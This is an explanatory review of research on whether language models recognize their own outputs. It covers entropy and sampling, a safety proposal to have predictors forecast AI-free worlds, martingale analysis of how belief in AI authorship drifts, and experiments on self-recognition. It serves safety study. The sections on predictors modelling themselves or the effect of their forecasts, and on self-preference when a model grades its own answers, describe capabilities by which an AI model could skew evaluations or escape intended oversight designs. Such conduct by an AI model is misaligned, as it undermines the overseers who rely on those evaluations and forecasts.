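# Whether language models recognize their own outputs in text they are asked to continue

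## Why does it matter whether a model knows its own text?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models and write everything one word at a time. The model predicts the next word, a program adds a word to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. So after the first word of an answer, the model is continuing text that it partly wrote itself.

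Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own writing apart from text by people or other models, whether it shows this in an explicit answer or only in what it does next. One reason it matters is that developers often have a model grade answers, some of them its own, and a model that favors its own prose grades poorly. A less familiar reason comes from AI safety, where some researchers want to use language models to forecast hypothetical worlds, including some in which the model does not exist.

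### How a language model writes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In their example, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, though in English most tokens are roughly words. The model learns these probabilities in pretraining by predicting the next token at every point in a very large body of text, while an algorithm adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that actually came next.

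To generate text with such a model, a program draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose it draws "all". The program appends the word, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text: 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". This repeats until the answer ends. As Jurafsky and Martin note, the model is conditioning on its own earlier output as well as on the prompt, the text that the user supplied. The word "all" enters the network in the same form whether a person typed it or the program drew it. If the model can tell the difference, it must do so from the text itself or from its own earlier computations.

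Nearly every experiment on this subject uses entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. It is defined as H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the four candidate next words after "So long and thanks for", the entropy is about 1.21 nats. For the four candidates after "all", it is about 0.71 nats, because the model now gives "the" a high probability. If the model gave a single token a probability of 1, the entropy would be zero.

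Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.82 nats if that token is "all" and 2.53 nats if it is "that".

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that when a model's own predictions supply the next token, its average surprise equals the entropy of those predictions. The two can differ when someone else writes the text. For example, where the entropy is 1.21 nats, a writer who chose "all" half the time and "that" half the time would cause an average surprise of 1.67 nats, while one who always chose "all" would cause 0.82. One word proves nothing, but over a few hundred words the gap can add up to statistical evidence of who wrote the text. This doesn't establish whether models use that evidence.

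The person running the model can also change how random the sampling is. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* define the sampling temperature T, which controls the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The program divides the network's raw score s(w) for each token by T before converting it to a probability: p(w) = e^(s(w)/T) / Σ e^(s(w′)/T). At T = 1, the program samples from the distribution the model learned. At T = 0.5, "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. As T approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token every time. A model therefore assigns higher probability to its own low-temperature text than the entropy of its learned distribution would suggest.

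### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a quiz question, the model may answer it or may add four more questions, because quizzes on the internet list questions one after another. Developers train a base model further to make it converse, and the result is called a post-trained model.

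The OLMo 3 models, which *Represented but misread* (2026) compares before and after post-training, illustrate this. The developers started with a single base model with 7 billion parameters and made one line of models for explicit reasoning and another for conversation. They trained each line first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers in which one was better (direct preference optimization), and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a reward makes good ones more likely. They made a third line by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

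Base models and post-trained models could differ greatly in self-recognition. Asvin G. and Lindsey observe that the text in pretraining is fixed in advance. The model's predictions never become its input, so recognizing its own output doesn't help it predict. Post-training typically trains the model to produce only the turns of one character, the Assistant, the persona that answers users by default. This might well lead the model to treat the Assistant's lines differently from everyone else's. Experimenters can test this hypothesis by running a base model and its post-trained descendant on the same text.

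### Asking about a world without the model

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the world. It compares the model's training data to the output of a camera, because the process that collects text from the internet records certain traces of what happens in the world, and the model learns to predict what that process would record. To do this well, the model needs some account of the people and events behind the text. A model of the author alone would not be enough, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings.

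On this view, prompting a model is conditioning it on some text. The model predicts what would follow in a world where that text exists. It can also infer earlier events from later ones. Hubinger and colleagues remark that if treasure hunters dig up a chest in Toronto tomorrow, the chest was very probably there yesterday. Likewise, if a prompt describes a researcher starting a project and then gives the heading of a report dated a year later, a good predictor has to infer what happened in between.

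Users can condition a model only on observations. They can show it a newspaper article reporting that a treaty was signed, but they cannot condition it on the signing itself. The model has to infer what sort of world would produce such an article. The treaty may be real, but the article could also be a hoax or part of a novel.

It seems this picture should not be taken very literally. When a reader of the paper's forum version objected that it was an extremely strong claim, Hubinger and colleagues replied that backward inference is a "conceptual handle" and that they do not expect to find the literal mechanism inside the network. They were also unsure how well the picture fits models after post-training. It is a way to think about what a very good predictor would do, and real models may do something else.

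If it is roughly right, though, the main reason to ask such a predictor about a world that does not contain it is that people act on forecasts, so a forecast can come true because somebody made it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a toy case in which a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 once investors have seen a forecast of 6. There is a little evidence of this with human subjects too. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI that stuck to one arbitrary prediction became more accurate over five rounds because participants drifted toward the choice it predicted. Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy was a system that answers as though nobody would ever read the answer, so that its forecasts cannot be self-fulfilling.

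Hubinger and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They concluded that it would probably require a world with no powerful AI at all, since other systems might anticipate the model's forecasts even if people ignored them. They also saw an advantage in the fact that humans would have done any research produced in such a world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the same approach, proposing questions that stipulate that the AI has no influence on reality. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) continues that program with a formal argument that a system could predict without pursuing goals of its own.

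### The second paragraph

A health institute might want new ideas about antibiotic resistance from a world where nobody built advanced AI. Its staff could write a title page for a review dated 2050 and a 300-word foreword that mentions in passing that earthquakes destroyed the main chip factories in the 2020s and that work on AI never recovered. They would then let the model write the review, paragraph by paragraph.

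When the model starts the first paragraph, everything on the page was written by a person and points to a world without advanced AI. From the second paragraph on, the model is continuing its own words. If its paragraphs run to 150 words, half the text is its own by the time it starts the third, and more than four fifths by the time it starts the tenth. If the model can recognize its own writing, the growing review is evidence that an advanced AI is at work, while the foreword is still evidence for a world without one. Because the institute could condition only on observations, there is no guarantee that the foreword will outweigh the review.

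A system that never writes would avoid this problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a design that returns a probability for a statement supplied by someone else, starts afresh with every question, and deliberately avoids feeding outputs back in. But such a system could not write the review the institute wanted, because it returns only a probability.

Hubinger and colleagues raised the problem of models predicting themselves in 2023 and argued that the standard sampling loop makes it especially likely. They classed it as a minor challenge, although they thought that a model confident it was predicting itself could output almost anything and be correct. They had no evidence about whether models recognize their own text. Their list of open problems includes how well models can predict whether a human or an AI wrote a given text, and whether it matters that the AI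 is the model itself. It also includes when current models predict other AI systems and when they predict themselves, and whether models can distinguish real internet data from invented prompts.

### Four abilities

Experiments on whether a model knows its own text have measured at least four different things, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

One kind of self-recognition is judging authorship when asked. The institute could show the model the fourth paragraph the model wrote, next to a paragraph on the same subject by a doctor or a rival model, and ask which one it wrote. The evidence is the model's explicit answer, which is either right or wrong.

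A model may continue its own text differently from other text without being asked who wrote it. To test this, an experimenter gives the model two versions of the unfinished review and compares its predictions, for instance their entropy. One version is on-policy, meaning that the model itself generated the text in this very context, and the other is off-policy, meaning that the text came from anywhere else. This test is closer to the institute's worry, because nobody asks the model who wrote the last page while it is writing a review. Still, a difference in entropy would not settle the matter, because a model could be more confident when continuing its own prose and still describe a world without AI just as faithfully as before.

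Another form of self-recognition is noticing words in one's own turn that someone else wrote. Suppose an editor dislikes how a model's paragraph opens, replaces its first sentence, and has the model continue from there. The inserted text is called a prefill. To notice it, the model might compare the sentence with what it had been about to write, which is a different task from identifying who wrote a finished page.

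The last ability is predicting one's own behavior, which involves no text to recognize. Before the model writes the fifth paragraph, the institute asks it whether that paragraph would recommend restricting antibiotics on farms, then later checks the prediction against what the model writes. Self-prediction could help with recognition, since a model that can predict its own choices can compare a text with them. But a model could also recognize its style without being able to predict what it would recommend.

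In experiments on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the model's explicit reports of prefills rely on a different internal mechanism from the one they had linked to its change in entropy. A model's result on an authorship quiz may therefore not predict whether it treats its own paragraphs differently when it continues them.

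## When would a predictor conclude that it is reading itself?

The health institute's review could go wrong if the model, somewhere after the first paragraph, starts to treat the page as the work of an AI. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which a predictor could go further and decide that it wrote the page itself. In the explicit case, the predictor receives text it generated and knows that it generated it. In the implicit case, the predictor has to infer this. For instance, a user might paste in an unsigned essay, and the predictor might infer that the most likely explanation is that it wrote the essay itself.

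### Writing real text and spotting fakes

If a predictor modeled the world perfectly, nobody could distinguish its text from text that the world produces, so it couldn't recognize its own output. An imperfect predictor leaves flaws in its text, but it can use them to recognize its own output only if it can find them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore compare a predictor's skill at generating realistic text with its skill at discriminating its own text from real text. A predictor may recognize its own output if it is better at discriminating, but will notice no flaws if it is better at generating.

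They expect discriminating to be easier, because some things are easier to check than to produce. Their example is the factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose a predictor has to continue a news report from a future in which somebody has found the primes. The real report would include them. The predictor can't find them, so it prints digits that merely look right. Multiplying the two printed numbers is easy, though, and a predictor that does so has strong evidence that the report is fake.

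Milder cases are common, such as a column of figures that does not add up to the stated total. Another reason to expect checking to have some advantage is that a language model chooses each token in one pass through the network, while every later pass can look back at that token.

The advantage isn't universal. Citing an essay by John Wentworth, Hubinger and colleagues note that checking may be harder than generating for some classes of problems. For example, it is often easier to write a program than to establish that it has no security holes. The ability to check also helps only if the predictor uses it while writing.

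If the predictor becomes convinced that it is predicting its own output, any output is correct, just as someone asked to guess the next word they will say can say any word and be right. The review would then not have to match what doctors would have discovered. Hubinger and colleagues expect AI companies to deal with this for commercial reasons, since a model in that state is useless. They suggest either hiding the text's origin from the predictor or training it to continue the text regardless of origin. They worry more that the predictor might begin to predict AI systems in general, or to model how its predictions affect the world.

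To start predicting AI systems in general, the predictor only needs to conclude that an AI wrote the page, not that it wrote the page itself. It might reach that conclusion by reading what it has just written.

### A coherent predictor's average belief does not move

The following calculation is original to this report and uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. Hubinger and colleagues do not put the argument in terms of probabilities.

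Let π be the predictor's current probability that an AI is writing the text. Let a(x) be the probability that an AI writer would choose token x next, and h(x) the probability that a human writer would. A coherent predictor mixes the two:

p(x) = π a(x) + (1 − π) h(x)

Once token x is on the page, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of an AI writer:

π(x) = π a(x) / p(x)

Now let a program draw x from the predictor's own distribution p, which is what sampling at temperature 1 does. The expected new probability is

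Σ p(x) · π a(x) / p(x) = π Σ a(x) = π

The factor p(x) cancels, and the probabilities a(x) sum to one, so on average the probability the predictor assigns to an AI writer stays the same. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale.

Suppose that people write A and B equally often, that AIs write A 90% of the time, and that π, the predictor's probability that the writer is an AI, starts at 0.10. The predictor gives A a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. If A comes up, π rises to 0.09/0.54 = 0.167. If B comes up, π falls to 0.01/0.46 = 0.022. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each letter, is 0.54 × 0.167 + 0.46 × 0.022 = 0.10.

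The identity is old and general. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) derive it from the law of total probability in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*. They give the example of an analyst who has seen five successes in a row and now assigns probability 0.84 to the hypothesis that the chance of success is unknown rather than exactly one half. A sixth success, which has a probability of about 0.80, would raise that to about 0.90, and a failure would lower it to about 0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss cancel, so the analyst's expected probability after the next observation is still 0.84. The same is true for any number of further observations.

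Individual runs can move far from the average, however. In the A-and-B example, a long text will almost always drive the belief close to 0 or 1. It ends near 1 in about one run in ten, because sampling from the mixture is equivalent to first drawing an author, who is an AI with probability 0.10, and then writing as that author to the end. By Ville's inequality, a standard result on martingales, the chance that the belief ever reaches a level c is at most π/c. The chance that this predictor's belief in an AI author ever exceeds 0.5 is therefore at most 0.20.

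For the institute this is mostly good news. If the foreword leaves a probability of 0.10 that an AI is writing, about a tenth of the reviews will turn into AI-written ones. With a foreword that leaves 0.001, about one in a thousand will. Reading its own paragraphs does not add to the risk that was there when the predictor started. (Every one of these reviews is in fact the work of an AI. A coherent predictor cannot discover this from its samples, because they match its own uncertainty exactly.)

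But a predictor's belief can be right on average and still be wrong in many individual cases. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor learns from records that show the expert's choices but not where the prize was, so it gives each box a probability of one half. When the expert opens box 1, the predictor correctly infers that the prize is there. If a program instead samples "box 1" from the predictor, the predictor is just as certain that the prize is there, though the true chance is still one half. Averaged over many runs, the probability it gives to the prize being in box 1 stays at one half, as the martingale identity requires, but in half of those runs the sampled box holds the frog.

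*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the equivalent in a language model. The model is asked who wrote a research paper, lacks the information, and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The name now appears where people who knew the answer would have put it, and the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system should treat its own outputs as interventions, which can provide evidence about what happens afterwards but not about hidden causes that came before. To do this, the system has to know which words are its own. The self-recognition that worries Hubinger and colleagues would therefore also protect a model from treating its own guesses as evidence about those causes.

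### What makes the belief drift

The result depends on p(x) canceling, which happens only if the text is drawn from the same distribution the predictor uses to evaluate it. If the text comes from another distribution q, the expected new belief is π Σ a(x) q(x)/p(x). This is greater than π whenever q gives more probability than p does to tokens that AI writers favor. At least four ordinary practices or defects can produce such a q.

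At temperature zero, sampling in the example always produces A, because A is always the likelier token. Each A multiplies the odds that an AI wrote the text by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

| Tokens so far, all A | Belief that an AI is writing | Chance of this run at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

The predictor would reach ten As in a row about once in 28 runs at temperature 1, and in every run at temperature zero.

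A more convincing foreword helps surprisingly little against this. Lowering the starting belief from 0.10 to 0.001 raises the number of tokens the predictor needs to pass one half from four to twelve. A starting belief of one in a million raises it to twenty-four. Real tokens carry much less evidence about their author than these do, so the counts for real text would be far larger, but the pattern would be similar as long as the drift continued.

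Intermediate temperatures have a weaker effect. At T = 0.5 the program draws A with probability 0.58, and the expected belief after one token is 0.106. Real models at low temperature also have habits that are more conspicuous than a preference for one letter and rare in human writing. Hubinger and colleagues found it hard to get sensible text at temperature zero from davinci, an OpenAI base model, because it tended to repeat itself and produce memorized sequences.

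**Picking the best of several samples.** The institute might have the model write each paragraph several times and keep the version the institute prefers. Suppose the program draws two tokens and keeps an A if there is one. The expected belief then rises from 0.10 to 0.136. If the program instead keeps a B when there is one, the expected belief falls to 0.064. So selection can move the belief either way, depending on what the selector prefers.

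If the institute selects for quality, whether that selection favors a human or an AI author probably depends on who writes the best reviews. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of chess, where an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990 but from a computer by 2022. Similarly, an unusually good medical review would once have been evidence of an unusually good doctor, but a predictor that knows about capable AI systems may now treat it as evidence of an AI author.

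Preference training and reinforcement learning push a model toward answers that score well, and there is no reason to expect the result to be a mixture of plausible authors. If this post-training raises the chance of an A from 0.54 to 0.80 without changing how the model judges authorship, the expected belief after one token is 0.138.

More simply, post-training may teach the model to assume from the outset that an AI writes the Assistant's turn, so its belief about who is writing would hardly change as the text continues. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) report in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* that Llama3-8b-Instruct reliably distinguished its own outputs from human ones while the base model did not, which is an early sign that post-training matters.

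Base models' starting assumptions can shift in a similar way. Hubinger and colleagues observe that as AI systems write more of the internet, any given article becomes more likely to have been written by an AI. The forum post *implications of predicting the next token* adds that the larger the share of GPT text in the training data, the more a model gains by considering that its input might be GPT text.

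The same formula applies to the factoring case, where the predictor can check an answer but cannot produce it. Suppose that people who print a factorization of RSA-2048 get it right 99% of the time and AIs get it right 1% of the time. The predictor cannot find the primes, so it prints a wrong answer and then checks it. Its probability that the writer is an AI rises from 0.10 to 0.099/(0.099 + 0.009) = 0.92 after a single line. A coherent predictor would have expected the right digits most of the time and written them just as often. This one writes from a different distribution than the one it judges by, so sampling at temperature 1 does not prevent the shift.

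Real language models may not be coherent enough for the martingale result to apply. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) showed models a series of 50 random zeros and ones and had them continue it. If a model's beliefs form a martingale, its average prediction should not change as it reads its own continuation. Most models passed this test for continuations of 25 digits, though GPT-4 often did not. Deviations were more frequent over 100 digits. Falck and colleagues call this failure "introspective hallucination" because the model's average prediction shifts when it queries itself. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model, and they suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may be the reason.

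In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a more natural test on two post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous list, so that it read its earlier answers before giving the next. In their main example, a common-sense question given to Llama, the average prediction shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the shift. The drift also came with lower accuracy. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, Llama scored 50% when it started with an empty list, compared with 78% both when it started with the five independent answers and when it answered directly.

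These experiments measured beliefs about digits and quiz answers, and a belief about authorship might behave differently. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that sampling at temperature 1 keeps a real model's beliefs from drifting. Kim and colleagues observed that beliefs settle, but they acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for a martingale and does not establish one. A model whose beliefs drift for a while and then stop may well have settled on the wrong ones.

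### "An AI writer"

Hubinger and colleagues give one example of a model attributing its own text to an AI. They gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, the heading "The future of AI", and at temperature zero it wrote a bland article about lost jobs, misuse and the importance of staying informed. The article was followed by the words "This article was written by", which the model completed with "an AI writer". When the same words came directly after the heading, with no article in between, the model completed them with "[Sophia]".

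The model apparently predicted a human author at first, then switched to an AI author once the text included its own prose. Hubinger and colleagues themselves raise several doubts about this interpretation. The model was already post-trained, and its reinforcement learning might have biased it toward calling itself an AI. The position of the question could also be responsible, since author credits at the bottom of an article may appear mostly in AI-written articles. One could separate this effect from that of the prose by putting the same closing words under an article written by a person. When Hubinger and colleagues returned to the model later, it gave different outputs even at temperature zero, so something about it had apparently changed.

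Output at temperature zero shows only which token the model ranked first at each step, and a token can rank first with much less than half the probability. Hubinger and colleagues infer from the ending that most of the model's probability was on an AI author by then, but the same ending could have appeared with a smaller share. "Sophia" is also an ambiguous name for the author of an article about AI, because a well-known humanoid robot has the same name.

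Still, the transcript is what one would expect from the calculation above. The model was post-trained and ran at temperature zero, two of the conditions under which the belief that an AI wrote the text should gradually strengthen. But a single anecdote is little evidence about a base model sampled at temperature 1.

### "An AI wrote this" and "I wrote this"

The transcript is also evidence only about the weaker conclusion, that some AI wrote the text. A model can reach that conclusion without knowing anything about itself. *Represented but misread* found that the cues separating AI from human texts are largely ordinary regularities of vocabulary and style, available to any reader. To conclude "I wrote this", a model would have to tell its own text from that of other AIs, including close relatives with very similar habits. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*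 (2026) uses separate tasks for the two distinctions, one asking whether a human or an AI wrote the prose and another asking which developer, model family and version produced it. A test that compares a model's text only with human text, as in the Llama3 result, leaves open which of the two conclusions the model has reached.

A predictor that concludes an AI is writing still has a definite target, which is what such an AI would write. The strange claim that any output would be correct applies only when the predictor concludes "I wrote this". A little more algebra, again as an illustration, shows how far that claim holds.

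Let σ be the predictor's probability that it is itself the author, and r(x) the probability that the other possible authors would write x next. Let q(x) now stand for its estimate of what it would write itself. Its prediction is

p(x) = σ q(x) + (1 − σ) r(x)

If the predictor knows itself perfectly and a program samples from it at temperature 1, then q and p are the same. For any σ below 1, the equation then has exactly one solution, p = r, so a predictor with any doubt about its authorship writes just what the other authors would have written. Its own text gives it no evidence about who wrote it, since the words are equally likely under both hypotheses. At σ = 1, the equation reduces to p = p, which every distribution satisfies. Hubinger and colleagues have this last case in mind.

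A predictor that knows its own probabilities exactly has this problem only when it is completely certain that it is reading itself, but one with slightly imperfect self-knowledge can make large errors well before that. If it overestimates its own chance of writing A by an amount e, solving the equation gives p(A) = r(A) + e σ/(1 − σ). If e is one percentage point and other authors write A half the time, so that r(A) = 0.5, the predictor writes A with probability 0.51 at σ = 0.5, 0.59 at σ = 0.9, and 0.99 at σ = 0.98. As the predictor grows surer that it is reading itself, small errors in its self-estimate increasingly determine what it writes, and evidence about the rest of the world matters less.

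A real network need not solve any equation of this kind. It may model its own behavior only crudely, or not at all. It could then assign some probability to being the author without this having much effect on its prediction of the next word.

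## Can models pick out their own text when asked?

The most direct way to test whether a model recognizes its own writing is to show it some text and ask. Researchers have done this since 2023, and for a long time their results seemed to contradict each other. It is now fairly clear that this was because some models do much better than chance on some versions of the task but can drop to chance when the experimenter changes the set-up.

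### Choosing between two texts

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had three post-trained models, Llama-2-7b-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each article already had a human-written summary. Each model then saw two summaries of the same article, its own and one by a person or another model, and had to pick the one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, and the two weaker models also scored above the 50% expected from guessing overall. But Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries only from the human ones, and GPT-3.5 had trouble distinguishing its own from GPT-4's.

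A few months later, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. Borrowing the idea of bank security questions, they had ten models write questions whose answers were meant to reveal which model wrote them, such as a request to pick any entity and describe three unique attributes of it. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. The researchers discarded answers that named a model or a company, then asked each model to pick its own answer out of two, three or five. Each model made over 45,000 choices.

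Some models beat chance in every setting, but others scored well below the roughly 50% expected from a model with no idea which answer was its own. GPT-3.5 picked its own answer over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time. Weaker models generally picked the answers of stronger ones, and the resulting order roughly matched public leaderboards, except for GPT-4. When Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship, the pattern hardly changed. They concluded that the models were picking the best answer, whoever wrote it.

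This would also explain why Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 failed to identify their own summaries when the alternative came from a stronger model. It explains GPT-4's result less well. If GPT-4 had simply picked the better summary, it should have distinguished its own summaries from Llama 2's more accurately than from GPT-3.5's, and it did not.

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can tell their own text from human text in *Me, Myself, and AI*. A model reads the opening of a text by a person, continues it, and then has to tell its continuation from the original. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their results as mixed across models but clearly above chance for some.

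*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adopted this task in a benchmark of 15 cognitive functions and tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025. The model is first given a pair of continuations, labeled as the work of two entities. In one version, it must identify which entity it is. In the other, it is given a new pair and must match each text to an entity. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on every function, so it beat chance at self-recognition, where guessing scores 50.

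However, the score is hard to interpret. In the matching version, the model only has to notice which new text resembles which old one, which it could do without any information about its own style. If the two versions count equally, a model that matches perfectly and guesses which entity it is would score 75.

Li and colleagues also report that three people in a pilot study all scored 100%, and therefore treat the task as trivial for humans. But these people presumably wrote none of the texts. If so, their scores show that people can tell human prose from machine prose, not that they can recognize their own.

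### Judging one text at a time

A model shown only one text has nothing to compare it with and must answer yes or no when asked whether it wrote the text. When Panickssery and colleagues tested this, scores dropped for all three models, and only GPT-4 could still distinguish its own summaries from others to any useful extent. Yet GPT-4 almost never answered "yes", even for its own summaries. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer "yes" regardless of who wrote the summary.

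Ackerman and Panickssery tested the base and post-trained chat versions of Llama-3-8B on texts shown one at a time, using about 1,000 texts from each of four collections. A trial counted as correct if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human text written for the same task. A model that gave "Yes" a 4% probability after its own text and 2% after the human text would therefore be counted as correct, even though it would have answered "No" both times.

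| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers drawn from Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of a human text | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model beat chance in every row except Wikipedia, where its difference from chance could easily be luck. The base model never beat chance, which again suggests that the ability comes from post-training. But the chat model's ability was weak, since 61% accuracy means getting about two out of five comparisons wrong.

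In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) then tested ten much stronger models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length and judged whether it had written each one. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, which Bai and colleagues called a consistent failure.

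### Why answering "no" scores 90%

An accuracy of 82% is lower than a model would get by answering "no" every time. Of the 1,000 texts, 100 are the model's own and 900 are not, so always answering "no" scores 90% without recognizing anything.

Let r be the share of its own texts that a model claims, which is its recall, and let f be the share of other models' texts that it wrongly claims. Its accuracy is then

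accuracy = 0.1 r + 0.9 (1 − f)

This exceeds 0.9 only if r is more than nine times f. The table compares four ways of answering. The last row shows a hypothetical model that labels as its own 60% of the texts it wrote and 15% of the others.

| Way of answering | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 10% | 100% | 18% | 50% |
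| "Yes" at random, one time in ten | 82% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Some real skill | 82.5% | 60% | 41% | 72.5% |

The last two rows have almost the same accuracy, though one model is guessing and the other has learned something. Their recall differs, but recall alone isn't enough either, since a model can reach 100% by claiming every text as its own. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct. A simpler remedy is to average the accuracy on the model's own texts with the accuracy on the others, as in the last column, so that a model that ignores the text scores 50%.

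So a score below 90% is not in itself evidence of failure, although Bai and colleagues treat 90% as the score to beat. Their other figures are stronger evidence. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok claimed almost none of their own texts as theirs. GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all texts, whoever wrote them. No model reached an F1 of 30%, and a model can get 18% by always answering "yes". One model's accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, close to what it would get by always answering "yes".

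Even a model with recall near zero may have some ability to recognize its own text. When only one text in ten is its own, a model maximizes its accuracy by answering "yes" only if it was more than nine times as likely as one of the others to produce that text. A model with weak evidence would then answer "no" every time, just like a model with none. GPT-5 showed similar caution in one case, leaning toward "no" in its written reasoning because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues also suggest that companies may have trained their models not to claim authorship. When a model must instead choose which of two texts is its own, even slight evidence can change its answer.

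Bai and colleagues ran another test in which the model had to name the author from a list of all ten models. Accuracy was between 10% and 11% for both text lengths, against 10% for guessing. The models named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of cases for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones, although those families had written only 40% of them. Only five models ever named themselves for the short texts and four for the long ones, and GPT-4.1 named itself every time.

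This result is stronger evidence against models knowing one another's styles than against their knowing their own, because nine tenths of the answers concern another model's text. The test also requires a model to know its own name, and GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a name that could not be real. When asked directly who they were, nine of the models always gave the right family, while GLM-4.5 said it was Claude half the time. So ignorance of their family does not explain why most models never named themselves. Their reasoning suggests that they associated good writing with a few famous models and attributed it to them.

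### The same models under different conditions

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, did the most to explain the disagreement, because they varied the test and kept the models the same. They used 21 models from seven companies, the newest from 2025, and 250 prompts of four kinds: summaries of how-to articles, general requests to a chatbot, questions on sensitive subjects, and programming problems. The competing text always came from another model. In the single-text version, they told the model that half the texts were its own, and they weighted its own texts and the others equally in the score, so a model that always said "no" got 50%.

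When shown pairs of texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly picked out their own about 80% of the time or more on all four kinds of text. Qwen 3 80B reached about 95% on the how-to summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored well below chance on several kinds, as the weaker models had in Davidson and colleagues' study two years earlier.

With single texts, most models dropped toward 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to eighth, and Qwen 3 80B from third to twelfth. Claude Opus 4.1 still did well on everything except code. GPT-4.1, which Bai and colleagues had counted among the failures, did well on all four kinds of text in both versions.

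A pair gives the model about twice as much text as a single passage and lets it look for differences, but the order of the texts influences the answer. Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the two texts reversed the choice of GPT-4 in 25% of cases, of GPT-3.5 in 58%, and of Llama 2 in 89%. Experimenters usually handle this by asking twice, once in each order, and averaging. That removes the bias but also hides any ability the model has to recognize its own text. A model that reverses itself on 89% of pairs is right exactly half the time on those, so its accuracy cannot exceed 55.5% even if it gets all the others right.

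The direction of the bias varies by model. Davidson and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus favored the last answer, while Llama 3 8B favored the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no such bias with two answers but leaned toward the last of three or five. Longer answers strengthened each model's existing bias.

The choice of comparison text matters at least as much. In the summary test, all three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. The Llama-3-8B chat model was also best at telling its own text from human text when shown pairs, partly because of length. Its texts were longer than the human ones in three of the four collections, and often longer than those of other models. After Ackerman and Panickssery cut all texts to the same length, the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its own text from that of other chat models. It could still tell its own text from human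 text, though usually less well. On the Wikipedia answers, its accuracy against human text rose after the cut, because the human answers had been longer and the difference in length had misled the model.

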